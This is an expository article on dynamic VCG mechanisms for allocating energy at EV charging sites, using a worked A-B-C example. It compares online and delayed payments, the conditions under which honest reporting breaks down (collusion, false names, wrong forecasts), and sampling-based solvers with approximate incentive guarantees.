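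The proof uses a property of MDPs that they call value-consistency. For any policy π, any hour t and any later hour t′,

E[ value before t′ + V^π(hₜ′) ] = value before t + V^π(hₜ)

The average is conditional on what is known at hour t. The value already obtained plus the value still expected may rise or fall during the day, but on average it stays the same. Such a quantity is called a martingale. In the example, the sum starts at 0 + 12. After the operator has charged B, the value obtained is 4 and the value still expected is either 10 or 6, depending on C, so the sum is either 14 or 10. The average is still 12 because 12 was the expected total at the start.

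With this property, the comparison of the two payments takes three steps:

1. The reported value v′ᵢ is the same in both formulas, because the operator makes the same decisions and nothing after the commitment period changes the user's value.
2. In the online discount, add the value that the site produced before the report to both V*(h) and V*(h₋ᵢ). The difference between them stays the same. The operator did not know about the user at that time, so this earlier value is the same with and without the user.
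3. Each term is now a sum of value obtained and value expected. By value-consistency, the first sum equals S on average and the second equals S₋ᵢ on average. The expected online discount is therefore the expected value of S − S₋ᵢ, which is the delayed discount.

In the A-B-C example, waiting doesn't change the expected discount for A's driver. If she reports in hour 1, the two terms in her discount, the expected totals with and without her, are 12 and 9. If she waits until hour 2, the operator charges B in hour 1, as it would have done anyway. Both terms are then 10 if C comes, and they are 6 and 0 if C stays away, so on average they are 8 and 5. Each is 4 lower than before because B's charge, worth 4, is already in the past, so the difference is still 3.

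The late report does change how her utility varies. If C comes, she gets no charge and no discount, so her utility is 0. If C stays away, she gets a charge worth 6 and a discount of 6, so she pays nothing and her utility is 6. Waiting gives her the same uncertain outcome as the delayed mechanism, with the same average of 3. Watching the entrance and reporting only if C hasn't come doesn't help her either, because reporting when C is there would earn her nothing.

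A's driver loses nothing by waiting here only because the optimal policy would have made A wait anyway. If C came nine days out of ten, and everyone knew it, the operator would charge A first. The expected total would be 15 with A and 13 without it, so A's driver would have a utility of 2. If she waited, B would take the first hour and A would charge only on the one day in ten when C stays away, for an average utility of 0.6. Her loss of 1.4 again equals the fall in the expected total, from 15 to 13.6.

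### Why the guarantee holds only on average

Both theorems give Bayes-Nash incentive compatibility. Neither mechanism makes honesty a dominant strategy, because some lies pay on particular days.

Under online payments, this is easiest to see with small lies that leave the allocation unchanged. If A's driver reports a value r below 8, the operator still charges B first, and A's expected contribution is r/2. She pays r/2 if she gets the charge and receives r/2 if C displaces her. The charge is still worth 6 to her, so her utility is 6 − r/2 in the first case and r/2 in the second.

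| A's report | Utility if C comes | Utility if C stays away | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2 | 4 | 3 |
| 6 (honest) | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 7 | 3.5 | 2.5 | 3 |
| 9 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

If she knew that C was coming, she would do better to report 7 and collect more compensation, and if she knew that C wasn't, she would do better to report 4 and pay less. Since she doesn't know, neither lie gains her anything on average, and honesty has the small advantage of making her utility certain.

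Delayed payments don't reward these small lies, because A's report then matters only if it changes who charges. But larger lies can still benefit a driver on particular days. When C comes, A gets a utility of 0 if she is honest, but would have got 2 by claiming to leave after hour 1. Making A wait was the right decision given the information available at the time, but it turned out to be a mistake. A driver with better information than the operator could have corrected that mistake by lying, and benefited from it.

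The other users' honesty matters for the same reason. Suppose C's driver always reports 3 instead of 10. A then gets the second hour every day. Under online payments, an honest A pays 3 each time, but she could report 4 and pay 2. Friedman and Parkes say the guarantee is only Bayes-Nash because it depends on the other users reporting truthfully.

The assumption concerns only the users who have yet to report, so it is somewhat weaker than it sounds. Parkes describes the guarantee as depending on everyone's honest play in the future. Earlier lies are already part of the state, and π* is optimal for the state as reported. A new user's utility depends on the others' reported values, true or not, so the user still wants the operator to maximize the total reported value. C's driver arrives last and doesn't need to trust anyone. If A is waiting, C's driver can have the slot by paying A's reported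 value, much as in a Vickrey auction, and honesty is the best report whatever the drivers of A and B have reported. A's driver has to rely on C's driver to report honestly.

The proof applies to each possible history separately, so a user who knows the history still cannot profit by lying. The operator can therefore publish past reports and decisions. Parkes assumes that they are public, but notes that a similar analysis works if they are secret.

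A dominant-strategy guarantee is possible when uncertainty about the future cannot make the operator's decisions worse. Friedman and Parkes show that VCG payments based on actual totals make honesty a dominant strategy exactly when the decision rule is "time monotonic", meaning that no user can raise the total value in any situation by reporting late or misstating their value. One of their examples is a web server handling page requests that all have the same cost of delay. If the server can switch between requests without penalty, it should always work on the one with the shortest remaining processing time. This rule is optimal whatever requests arrive later, so no user can raise the total value by misreporting.

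An imperfect rule can also qualify. In another example, devices join a shared wireless network, and the operator rearranges the links each time, at some cost. A device could save part of this cost by joining later, but if the cost is small enough, the device would lose more by going without a connection. It might gain by claiming to have arrived earlier, but it cannot do so. The A-B-C site does not qualify, because the best use of the first hour depends on whether C comes, and the operator has to commit that hour before it knows.

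### Risk, timing and computation

The two mechanisms make the same decisions and have the same expected payments, so the choice between them depends on practical matters. The theory assumes that users care only about their average utility, but real drivers may mind whether a charge costs 0 or 6. Online payments remove this uncertainty for honest users. Parkes and Singh also show that with online payments, as long as an extra user never lowers the expected total, an honest user can't end up worse off than by staying away. With delayed payments this is true only on average, and B's driver loses 2 whenever C comes.

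In effect, the operator insures its users. A's driver gives up 3 on the good days and gets 3 on the bad ones. In the example this costs the operator nothing, because its revenue becomes steadier too, at 6 every day instead of 12 or 0. The revenue is this steady only because the example has just one uncertain arrival. At a real site, it would still vary with who turned up.

Timing also favors online payments. Under the delayed mechanism, the operator has to be able to bill drivers who left hours ago, and can't tell drivers the price of a charge when they ask. To shorten the delay, Friedman and Parkes suggest keeping a "virtual world" for each user, a simulation of the site without that user, and settling the bill once the difference between the real total and the virtual one stops changing. This happens when both have the same cars waiting with the same needs and the same capacity available,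 because what follows will then be the same in both. At a quiet site this may take an hour or two, but at a busy one a single extra car can shift the whole queue for the rest of the day. Friedman and Parkes also observe that an operator with a forecast doesn't need to wait, because it can use the estimated long-term values with and without the user. Parkes and Singh developed this idea into the online mechanism.

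Some sites never close, so they have no end of day at which to settle accounts. Parkes and Singh note that the model extends to an infinite horizon if all users discount the future at the same rate. For that case, Parkes suggests collecting a payment from each user in every period, so that the user's utility keeps pace with the value their presence adds.

Delayed payments also take a lot of computation because of the virtual worlds. For each user, the operator has to work out the decisions that π* would have made in every remaining hour without that user, so a site with 50 cars in a day would need 50 alternative versions of the day. Online payments require only two numbers for each user, V*(h) and V*(h₋ᵢ), and users who report in the same hour share the first. In the example, the operator needs 12, 9 and 11 in hour 1, and 10 and 6 in hour 2 if C comes. An operator that has solved the whole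 MDP by backward induction can usually look these numbers up, because a state without user *i* is normally one of the states it has solved. If the MDP is too large to solve fully, the operator can try to estimate the values of those few states alone. Parkes and colleagues point out that neither the decisions nor the online payments require a value function for every possible state.

But online payments rely more on the forecast. The delayed mechanism uses it only to make decisions, then computes the bills from the users who actually came. The online mechanism also uses it to set the discounts. A forecast error that doesn't change anyone's charging can therefore change online payments, but not delayed ones.

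Oddly, the online mechanism pays users who don't get any energy. When C displaces A, the operator pays A's driver 3 for having waited. The operator planned from the start to make A wait, and this payment is part of the same arrangement under which she pays 3 when she does get a charge. Without it, her average utility would be only 1.5, and she would do better by claiming to leave after hour 1, which guarantees her 2.

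A site that pays people for not charging might attract people who never wanted to charge. Suppose someone with no use for energy arrives in A's place and reports A's type. On days when C comes, they receive 3. On other days they owe 3 for a charge that is worthless to them, so on average they make nothing. They could profit if they could predict when C will come, or if they could collect the compensation on some days and leave without paying on the others. An operator using these payments would therefore want a deposit or a payment card from each driver before making any promises.

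In at least one setting, an operator can avoid such payments without giving up efficiency. Mierendorff (2013), in *The Dynamic Vickrey Auction*, studies the sale of a single object over a fixed number of periods to buyers who arrive at random and can wait. Each buyer's value may depend in any way on when they get the object. He constructs an efficient, incentive-compatible mechanism in which the only payment is from the winner to the operator. The winner never pays more than the object is worth to them, and the operator can set the price without later information.

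The construction works because, under the efficient rule, each buyer could win in only one period. Only their value for that period matters, and a winner pays the lowest value they could have reported for it and still won. If all buyers are present at once, this is the ordinary Vickrey price.

A site with one full battery to sell in an evening would fit this description. Suppose A's driver is there for both hours and values the charge at 6, and C, who values it at 10, has a one-half chance of coming in hour 2. The operator should hold the battery until hour 2, which raises the expected total value from 6 to 8. Without A the expected total is 5, so the online VCG mechanism would again pay A's driver 3 if C came and took the charge. Mierendorff's mechanism would pay her nothing. But his result is for the sale of a single object, so it does not apply directly to most charging sites, which have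 new capacity to allocate every hour and serve many cars that need several hours of it.

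## When does the honest equilibrium break down?

Parkes and Singh assume in their theorems that the operator can delay decisions, that it shares a correct forecast with every user, and that users act alone. Whether users participate willingly and the budget balances depends on further conditions. Real charging sites are unlikely to meet all of these conditions, and the A-B-C example is small enough that we can calculate how much a user gains by lying when one of them fails.

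### When the operator cannot wait

Suppose the site must charge a car in the hour when its driver reports, or never. If A's driver is honest, the operator can charge only one of A and B. Charging A is worth 6 + 5 = 11 and charging B is worth 4 + 5 = 9, so the operator charges A. Without A the expected total is 9, which gives A's driver a utility of 11 − 9 = 2.

If she reports an hour late, the operator charges B in hour 1. She then gets a charge only if C stays away, but she pays nothing for it because nobody else wants it. Her average utility is half of 6, or 3, so the lie gains her 1. The expected total also rises, from 11 to 12, because her late report leads the operator to do what it would have done if it had been free to stall.

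A milder rule fails in the same way. Suppose the operator can give A either hour but must commit to one when A arrives. Committing to hour 2 means turning C away, for a total of 4 + 6 = 10. The operator therefore still charges A first, and A's driver still does better by waiting. A site that assigns fixed slots on arrival, like the one in *Press Start to Charge*, would have this problem if it used VCG payments.

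Parkes and Singh state in a general corollary that the delayed VCG mechanism cannot be Bayes-Nash incentive compatible if users have any patience and the operator could raise the expected value of its policy by stalling. Both parts of the condition matter. B's driver has to leave after hour 1, so she can't gain by reporting late. And if C's probability p is above 2/3, the operator would charge A first even if it could stall. A's driver would then earn 6(1 − p) by reporting late, less than the 2 she gets by being honest.

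Parkes and colleagues later gave a formal condition. In every state in which a user arrives, the optimal policy has to be worth at least as much as an alternative: taking the decision that would have been best without the new user, then returning to the optimal policy. If A can still charge in hour 2 after the operator has ignored her in hour 1, this alternative is worth 12. The charge-now-or-never policy is worth only 11. They also give a simpler condition that is enough to guarantee stalling:

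K(hₜ) ⊇ K(hₜ without θᵢ)

In words, every decision that was feasible without the new user is still feasible with them. A "decision" here includes what happens to the new user. The charge-now-or-never operator can charge B whether or not A has reported. But once A has reported, charging B also turns A away for good, so it is a different decision.

### When the forecast is wrong

Suppose the operator can stall, but believes that C will come with probability 0.8 when the true probability is 1/2. It compares 6 + 8 = 14 for charging A first with 4 + 8 + 1.2 = 13.2 for charging B first, and chooses A. Without A it would expect a total of 12, so an honest A has a utility of 2. If A's driver knows the true probability, she can report an hour late and average a utility of 3. Once again the lie corrects the operator's mistake, raising the true expected total from 11 to 12.

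Lies of this kind don't always help. Parkes notes that a user whose beliefs differ from the operator's may expect to gain by lying, even if those beliefs are wrong. Suppose 0.8 is correct and A's driver wrongly believes 1/2. She still waits, expecting 3, but averages only 1.2, and the expected total falls from 14 to 13.2. Publishing the operator's forecast would help only if drivers trusted it more than their own guesses.

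Under online payments, a wrong forecast also rewards smaller lies. Let q be the operator's probability that C will come and p the true one, and suppose A's driver reports a value r that is low enough for the operator to charge B first. Her discount is r(1 − q). She receives this amount if C comes, and otherwise pays rq for a charge worth 6 to her. Her average utility is

p · r(1 − q) + (1 − p)(6 − rq) = 6(1 − p) + r(p − q)

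The last term disappears if the forecast is correct. She gains by exaggerating if C is more likely to come than the operator thinks, and by understating if C is less likely. Any error therefore gives her a reason to lie, although a small error gives her only a small one. Delayed payments don't reward these small lies, so under them, only an error that puts q on the wrong side of 2/3 gives her a reason to lie in this example.

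The formula also covers a person who has no use for energy but poses as A's driver. The first term is then zero, which leaves r(p − q). Suppose the operator believes 1/2 but the true value is 0.8. An impostor who reports 6 then makes an average profit of 6 · 0.3 = 1.8, and reporting just under 8 would raise it to almost 2.4.

The other drivers pay for this. Without the impostor, B and C would charge for free, because neither keeps anybody else from charging. With the impostor, B pays 3 and C pays 6, and the operator collects 6 a day, just as it did with the real A, so its accounts would show nothing unusual. Delayed payments would remove the profit, because the delayed payment for a report like A's is zero whether or not C comes.

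### When other users lie

Dishonesty by other drivers has the same effect as a wrong forecast, because the operator plans for the reports it expects. Suppose C comes with probability 0.8, and the operator knows this, but on some days C's driver arrives without reporting, so the operator receives a report from C only half the time. The operator still charges A first to keep hour 2 free for C, and A's driver gets 2 by being honest and 3 by waiting.

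In principle, the operator could forecast reports instead of arrivals. With a probability of 1/2 it would charge B first, and A's driver would have nothing to gain by waiting. But the operator would have to know how the other users lie, and they might lie differently once it accounted for their lies. If it learned the forecast from past reports, users might also lie to influence the forecast.

### When one user's type predicts another's

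Parkes and Singh also assume that types are independent. Suppose instead that A's driver values a charge at either 5 or 6, and that the higher value is a sign of a busy evening. C comes with probability 1/2 if A's value is 5, and with probability 0.6 if it is 6. If A doesn't report, the operator assumes that C comes with probability 1/2. The operator charges B first in every case.

A driver with a value of 5 who reports honestly has a utility of 11.5 − 9 = 2.5. If she reports 6 instead, the operator raises its estimate of the probability that C comes to 0.6 and the expected total to 12.4, so her discount is 3.4. If C comes, she receives 3.4. If not, she pays 2.6 for a charge worth 5 to her, leaving her with 2.4. C still comes half the time, so she averages 2.9 and gains 0.4 by lying. She gains because the operator rewards her as if she had made C more likely to come, when her report can only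 change the operator's estimate.

Using the same probability for both totals in the discount removes this incentive to lie but creates another. If she reports 6, the total without her is then 10 and her discount is only 2.4, so she no longer gains by lying. But a driver whose value really is 6 now gains by reporting 5. If she is honest, her average gain is 12.4 − 10 = 2.4. If she reports 5, her discount is 2.5, so she receives 2.5 if C comes and otherwise pays 2.5 for a charge worth 6. Her average gain is then 0.6 · 2.5 + 0.4 · 3.5 = 2.9.

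Delayed payments avoid both problems, because the amount they subtract depends on the cars that actually came, and A's report can't change that. The proof that online and delayed payments are equal on average assumed that a user's report doesn't change the forecast for everyone else. Cavallo, Parkes and Singh (2009), in *Efficient Mechanisms with Dynamic Populations and Dynamic Types*, give a similar condition for a related mechanism, requiring future arrivals to be independent of past arrivals, given the operator's decisions. Adding the common cause to the state can sometimes satisfy this condition, but not when only the drivers know the cause.

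### Who takes part, and who covers the cost

An honest mechanism is of little use if drivers would rather stay away, or if it loses money every day. Parkes and Singh give one condition for each problem. The condition for participation is value-monotonicity:

V*(h) − V*(h₋ᵢ) ≥ 0

for every user *i* who arrives, in every state. A new user, in other words, never lowers the expected total. This secures participation because the difference is exactly an honest user's utility under online payments, and their average utility under delayed ones.

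The condition holds whenever the operator can ignore a new user. Parkes and Singh mention robots as an exception, since a new robot can get in the way of the others. A parked car can do this too. Suppose A's car blocks the only charging bay for both hours. The expected total is 6 with A and 9 without it, so the discount is −3 and A's driver pays 9 for a charge worth 6. She will go elsewhere if she learns the price before she parks, which is the efficient outcome, but if she learns it afterwards, she has lost 3 by coming.

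The condition for the budget is no-positive-externalities:

V*(h) − E[vᵢ] ≤ V*(h₋ᵢ)

The left side is what the others can expect when user *i* is there, and the right side is what they can expect otherwise. So a new user may leave the others worse off or unaffected, but not better off on average. The user's expected payment is the right side minus the left:

E[pᵢ] = V*(h₋ᵢ) − (V*(h) − E[vᵢ]) ≥ 0

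If no user's expected payment is negative, the operator doesn't lose money on average. The A-B-C site meets the condition:

| User | Others' expected total with the user | Others' expected total without the user | Average payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 12 − 3 = 9 | 9 | 0 |
| B | 12 − 4 = 8 | 11 | 3 |
| C, once there | 10 − 10 = 0 | 6 | 6 |

Parkes and Singh warn that the condition can fail when users both provide and consume resources. Suppose a household next to the site has solar panels and tells the operator in hour 1 that it will have one spare unit in hour 2, which it would otherwise waste. The operator can then charge B in hour 1 and both A and C in hour 2, which raises the expected total from 12 to 4 + 6 + 5 = 15. The household uses no energy, so its value is 0 and its payment is 0 − 3 = −3, which means the operator pays it 3.

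Nobody else pays anything, because there is now enough energy for everyone and no driver keeps another from charging. The operator used to collect 6 a day and now loses 3, because the household receives the full value of what it adds and has ended the shortage that the drivers paid for causing.

The operator would run a deficit even if the energy weren't free. If it came from a battery and cost the household 1 in wear, the operator would use it only when both A and C needed it. A and B would pay 0.5 each, C would pay 1, and the operator would still lose 1.5 a day. A flat connection fee could cover this loss without affecting honesty among those who pay it, but it might drive away users who gain little from the site. Some other mechanisms balance the budget under different conditions.

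### Departure times and the revelation principle

The revelation principle can also fail when users can overstate their departure. In Parkes's example, the operator wants to serve only drivers who can stay for two hours, so it takes a deposit of 3 in hour 1 and returns 2.01 in hour 2.

The usual argument for the principle is that the operator can replace any mechanism with one that asks for the user's type and then plays the user's best strategy for them. Here, a patient driver's strategy includes sending a signal in hour 2 to claim the refund. An impatient driver has left by then and cannot send it. But if she tells the new mechanism that she is staying, the operator sends the signal for her, and she gets the charge for 0.99. She could not have done this under the original mechanism. A designer who considered only single-report mechanisms would wrongly conclude that no payments could achieve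 the operator's aim.

Parkes rules out this lie by requiring "still here" signals, which he calls heartbeats. The user still reports a type only once, but an impatient driver can't send the second heartbeat and so loses the whole deposit. Parkes also notes that the principle holds without heartbeats if users can't report arriving earlier or leaving later than they actually do.

The efficient VCG mechanism doesn't need this repair to make honesty optimal. Suppose B's driver falsely claims she can stay for both hours. The operator then charges A first and plans to charge B in hour 2 if C stays away, for an expected total of 6 + 5 + 2 = 13. Without B the expected total would be 11, so her discount is 2. If C comes, she receives 2. If C stays away, she owes 2 for a charge scheduled after she has left. Her average payoff is 0, compared with 1 if she is honest.

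This assumes that the operator can bill a driver who has left. If it can't, but still sends her the compensation on days when C comes, she averages 1 by lying, the same as by being honest. With heartbeats, the operator could pay compensation only to drivers who are still there. The failure of the revelation principle matters more to operators who want something other than efficiency, such as the highest revenue or priority for certain users.

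### Collusion and false identities

All of these guarantees apply only to a user who lies alone. Suppose A and C belong to the same delivery company. If both report honestly, A's average utility is 3 and C's is 2 (half of 4), for a total of 5. Now suppose A reports a value of almost zero. The operator still gives energy to B first, and then to C if C comes or to A if not. But C now pays almost nothing for displacing A, and the company's average utility rises to 8. B's payment also falls to almost zero, and the operator's revenue drops from 6 to nearly nothing.

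Understating her value costs A's driver nothing on average, so C's driver could buy this favor from a stranger for very little.

A user can also collude with themselves by registering under several names. Suppose a car gets no benefit from less than a full unit, and the household with the spare solar unit registers as two households with half a unit each. Without either half, the operator couldn't charge the extra car, and the expected total would fall by 3. Each registered household therefore receives 3, so the real household gets 6 for the same energy, and it would get 12 with four names.

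Sessa, Walton and Kamgarpour (2016), in *Exploring the Vickrey-Clarke-Groves Mechanism for Electricity Markets*, describe the same problem using the Swiss market for control reserves, which are power plants and consumers that stand by to balance the grid. The grid operator needs 800 megawatts. One plant offers them for 40,000 francs and another for 50,000, so under VCG the first plant wins and receives 50,000. If four newcomers then offer 200 megawatts each for nothing, they win and receive 40,000 francs each. The four could be a single plant bidding under four names, which would collect 160,000 francs in total even though its true cost of supplying the 800 megawatts is above 40,000.

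Sessa and colleagues trace the problem to participants who become more valuable when others join. Half a unit of solar power is worth nothing alone but 3 with the other half. They call the opposite property payoff monotonicity, which means that no participant's VCG utility rises when the set of participants grows. They prove that the outcome is in the "core" for every possible set of participants if and only if this property holds. An outcome is in the core if no group could do better by making its own deal. The outcome with the four newcomers is not in the core, because the grid operator and the first plant could agree on a much lower price. When the outcome is in the core, losing bidders can't gain by colluding and nobody gains by using false names.

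Few electricity markets meet the condition. Karaca and Kamgarpour (2018), in *Core-Selecting Mechanisms in Electricity Markets*, note that VCG is known to resist these manipulations only if each plant's costs rise at an increasing rate and the market's constraints have a special structure that power networks generally lack. *On the theory and applications of mechanism design and coalitional games* (2020), which also studies electricity markets, derives three conditions under which VCG resists them, but calls these conditions restrictive.

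Karaca and Kamgarpour propose payments that always lie in the core. With these payments, losing bidders can't profit from collusion, and a bidder using false names can't earn more than VCG would have paid for a single honest bid. The payments also avoid a deficit in markets where participants both buy and sell. However, honesty is no longer a dominant strategy, although one version of the mechanism keeps the possible gain from lying as small as core payments allow. They also point out that no mechanism can stop all the bidders from raising their prices together.

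These electricity studies cover markets where all bidders are present at once. False names create additional opportunities for manipulation when bidders come and go. *False-name-proofness in Online Mechanisms* (Todo, Mouri and colleagues, 2012) shows this with an auction for one item. The auction first collects bids from a set number of bidders, two in the paper's example, to estimate a reasonable price. If the highest bidder so far is still present, the auction then sells to them at the second-highest bid. Honesty is a dominant strategy if everyone uses one name and nobody can overstate their stay.

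The first bidder in the example is present in periods 1 to 3, and the second arrives in period 4. If the first bidder is honest, she doesn't get the item, however much she values it. If she registers a second name in period 2 with a tiny bid, the auction counts two bidders and sells her the item for the amount of that bid. She could also leave and come back under a new name, which at a charging site would mean unplugging the car and logging in with another account.

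Todo and colleagues identify which allocation rules are safe against false names when each user wants one item. Suppose a user could win with a set of false names, all active within her true stay. A safe rule must also let her win under her own name if her value is at least the sum of the values reported under the winning names. They prove that a rule has this property exactly when some payments make a single honest report a dominant strategy. Identity checks don't fully replace such a rule, because a user can ask friends, family or employees to report for her. Accepting reports only from plugged-in cars makes this harder, since every extra name active at the same time needs its own car and charger.

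The problem is worse when users want combinations of items, as with cars that need several hours of charging or none. Lesca, Todo and Yokoo report in *Coexistence of Utilitarian Efficiency and False-name-proofness in Social Choice* that efficiency and resistance to false names are incompatible in auctions for combinations of items, under a further condition.

### Can users be honest without sharing a forecast?

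The assumption that everyone shares a correct forecast is probably the hardest to defend. The most ambitious way to weaken it is to require ex post incentive compatibility, which means that reporting honestly is a best response for each user whatever types the others have, as long as the others also report honestly. Users then don't need a forecast. Parkes notes that this guarantee is equivalent to a dominant-strategy one if users learn nothing about other reports before making their own, but weaker if they do.

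The earlier example with Alice, Bob and Carol shows the difference when VCG payments are calculated with hindsight. Suppose Carol can see earlier reports and decides to report 1,000 if Alice has reported 100, and her true value of 60 otherwise. Alice's price is then 80 if she is honest but 60 if she reports 90. Honesty is therefore not Alice's best response to this strategy, though it is still her best response if Carol is honest.

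The payments described so far don't provide even the ex post guarantee at the A-B-C site, because A's driver would lie if she knew that C was coming. Cavallo and colleagues aim for a weaker guarantee, called within-period ex post incentive compatibility, under which a user who knew everything about the past and the other users' current types would still want to be honest. Users then don't need beliefs about others who are already there, but everyone still has to agree on the probabilities of what comes next.

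In 2007 Parkes suggested looking for guarantees that lie between Bayes-Nash and dominant-strategy incentive compatibility. One option is to predict only a set of reasonable strategies for each user and design a mechanism that works well for all of them. Another is to assume only that users avoid strategies that are never better than some alternative and sometimes worse. A third is to assume that users minimize their maximum regret, which is the most they could have gained by reporting something else. He listed these as directions for research, without showing that any leads to an efficient online mechanism.

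A's driver can apply the regret criterion without knowing C's probability. Under online payments with a forecast of 1/2, reporting a value r below 8 gives her r/2 if C comes and 6 − r/2 if not. The most she could have had is almost 4 in the first case and almost 6 in the second, so her regret is about 4 − r/2 if C comes and r/2 if not. An honest report of 6 has a maximum regret of 3, but a report of 4 has a maximum of only 2, so she would understate her value. Under delayed payments, honesty has a maximum regret of 2 and no other report does better. At this small site, at least, a driver who wanted to limit her regret could therefore be honest under delayed payments without knowing the forecast.

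## What if the decision process is too large to solve, or its probabilities are unknown?

The A-B-C site is small enough to solve on paper. Most real sites have too many states for backward induction, and a new site has no records for estimating the probabilities, so their operators must approximate. This affects honesty as well as efficiency, because under VCG payments a user may profit from a lie that corrects the operator's mistakes. An operator can make such mistakes even with a correct forecast, if its calculations don't make full use of it.

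### Estimating one state at a time

The online VCG mechanism needs only a few results each hour: the best decision, and the expected totals with and without each new user. Kearns, Mansour and Ng (2001), in *A Sparse Sampling Algorithm for Near-Optimal Planning in Large Markov Decision Processes*, describe an algorithm that estimates such values for a single state and ignores most of the MDP. It requires a simulator that takes a state and a decision and returns a reward and a random next state. An operator with a forecast can build one by drawing arrivals from it. The algorithm has five steps:

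1. From the current state, simulate each possible decision m times, and note the reward and the next state each time.
2. Do the same from every state reached, until the resulting tree is H hours deep.
3. Give the states at the bottom a value of zero.
4. Work back up the tree. The estimated value of a decision is its reward plus the average estimated value of the m states that followed it. The estimated value of a state is that of its best decision.
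5. Carry out the best decision at the top. In the next hour, discard the tree and start again from the state that actually occurred.

This is backward induction on a random sample of possible futures. Suppose the operator of the A-B-C site always charges one of the waiting cars, and simulates hour 2 twice for each choice. The estimates depend on how often C turns up in the simulations:

| C comes in | Estimate for charging A first | Estimate for charging B first |
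|---|---|---|
| Neither simulation | 6 | 10 |
| One of the two | 11 | 12 |
| Both | 16 | 14 |

The operator simulates each choice separately, so it may be comparing numbers from different rows. It wrongly charges A first if C comes in both simulations for A, or in one simulation for A and neither for B. This happens with probability 3/8. Each mistake lowers the expected value by 1, so the policy is worth 12 − 3/8 = 11.625. With 100 simulations of each choice, the operator would make this mistake only about 3% of the time.

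If each state has d possible decisions, the number of simulated steps grows as (dm)^H. The algorithm's main attraction is that this growth doesn't depend on the number of states. Kearns and colleagues explain that a small sample may poorly represent everything that could happen next, but it can still give a good estimate of the average value, which is all the operator needs.

The drawback is that the number of simulated steps grows exponentially with the number of hours looked ahead. With three decisions and six simulations of each, looking four hours ahead takes about 111,000 simulated steps, but looking 24 hours ahead takes about 10³⁰. Kearns and colleagues show that this growth is unavoidable without further assumptions about the MDP. A large number of decisions is also a problem. At the site described earlier with 60 million possible decisions in a single state, looking just one hour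 ahead with six simulations of each decision would take 360 million steps.

The accuracy guarantee requires impractically large samples. Kearns and colleagues state it for problems in which later rewards count for less, but note that it extends to a fixed number of periods. Suppose each hour's reward is at most 1 and counts for 10% less with every hour of delay, so the total can't exceed 10. If there are three possible decisions each hour, guaranteeing a policy within 1 of the optimum requires a tree 79 hours deep and more than 50 billion simulations of each decision, according to their formula. An operator would use a much shallower tree and far fewer simulations, and would not know exactly how accurate the results were.

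### How much a lie can gain

Under delayed payments, an honest user's expected utility is the amount they add to the total that the operator's policy achieves. With two simulations per choice, this is 11.625 − 9 = 2.625 for A's driver. If she reports an hour late, the operator sees only B in hour 1 and charges B without simulating, and her expected utility rises to 3. The lie gains her 0.375, which is the amount by which the sampled policy falls short of the optimum. She can plan it knowing only that the operator uses simulations, without knowing how they will turn out.

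Parkes and colleagues show that the accuracy of the sampling limits how much a user can gain by lying. They guarantee an ε-Bayes-Nash equilibrium, in which no user can raise their expected utility by more than ε by lying if the others are honest. This is an ordinary equilibrium for users who ignore gains smaller than ε, or for whom the effort of working out a better lie would reduce their utility by at least ε.

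If the operator sets the sampling accuracy to ε, two errors are limited:

- The policy's true expected value, V^ss, is never more than ε below V*.
- The number calculated at the top of the tree, V̂, is on average within ε of V*, above or below.

With delayed payments, only the first error matters. An honest user gets at least V*(h) − ε, minus a term for the total without them. The best possible lie would lead the operator to the optimal policy and give the user V*(h) minus the same term, so lying gains the user at most ε.

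Online payments add the second error, because the operator calculates the discounts from the estimates. The exact discount is V*(h) − V*(h₋ᵢ). The online discount, V̂(h) − V̂(h₋ᵢ), can differ from it by up to 2ε on average, since each estimate can be off by ε in either direction. The delayed discount is V^ss(h) − V^ss(h₋ᵢ) in expectation, which can differ from the exact discount by only ε because both terms can only be too low. The two kinds of payment therefore differ by at most 3ε on average. Parkes and colleagues add this to the ε from the delayed mechanism and conclude that honesty is a 4ε-equilibrium.

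The last step of the proof does not fully justify the 4ε bound on the gain from lying. Payment errors can make honesty look worse by 3ε and the lie look better by 3ε, which would give a total of 7ε. The 4ε bound holds for lies told on arrival, because the estimate without the user is then the same for the lie and the honest report, and a direct calculation puts the gain at no more than 3ε. For late reports, the published argument supports only the 7ε bound. In both cases, the possible gain shrinks in proportion to ε.

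The A-B-C site shows how the second error arises. The operator takes the higher of two noisy estimates, so it tends to pick one that is too high. With two simulations per choice, its estimate of the total averages 13.125, although even the optimal policy achieves only 12. The overestimate goes into A's discount, and if A reports honestly, her average utility is 4.125. She can raise this to about 4.56 by reporting a value close to zero. The operator then charges A first slightly less often and overestimates the total by more.

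In 2004, Parkes and colleagues tested their mechanism in a simulated café with five wireless channels. Up to five customers arrived in each of 50 periods. They valued a period of connection at 1, 2 or 3 and stayed for 1, 2 or 6 periods. The operator looked four periods ahead and simulated each decision six times. For comparison, a second operator offered connections to waiting customers in random order at a fixed price. This operator chose the price and the length of connection in advance to maximize expected total value.

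The sampled mechanism achieved a higher total value than the fixed price, especially when demand was moderate, and generally raised more revenue. To measure accuracy, Parkes and colleagues used a café small enough to solve exactly, with two channels and at most two arrivals per period. Sampling reached up to 96% of the optimal value there in less than 1% of the computing time. They also saved time by leaving out customers who could not plausibly get a channel because enough better candidates were waiting. This removed about half of the customers from the tree in the standard setting and improved accuracy in the small café.

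The simulation results are good evidence that sampling can lead to good decisions. They don't show how large ε is, because the simulation measured value, revenue and computing time but not how much a customer could gain by lying. Looking only four periods ahead also limits accuracy, however many simulations the operator runs. A six-period connection occupies a channel beyond the end of the tree, so the operator doesn't count everything it gives up by granting one.

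### Newer solvers

The argument of Parkes and colleagues relies only on the two error limits of sparse sampling, so an operator could use any other solver with those limits and get the same kind of guarantee. Reinforcement learning, in which a program improves its policy by trial and error, often in a simulator, can handle much larger problems. But a trained policy usually has no proof that it is close to optimal in every state, so the ε in the incentive guarantee is unknown.

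The operator can estimate roughly how far the policy falls below the optimum by comparing it with perfect hindsight on simulated days. At the A-B-C site, hindsight averages 13 and the sampled policy 11.625, so the policy is at most 1.375 below the optimum. The true shortfall is 0.375. However, this check measures only the average shortfall, and a user may still gain by lying in a state that seldom occurs.

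The operator can also use reinforcement learning to set prices. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes a method in which the operator approaches users one after another and offers each a menu of items at posted prices. The program treats the users' values as a hidden part of the state and infers them from what earlier users bought. This helps most when users' values are correlated, because one user's purchase then gives information about the next user's values.

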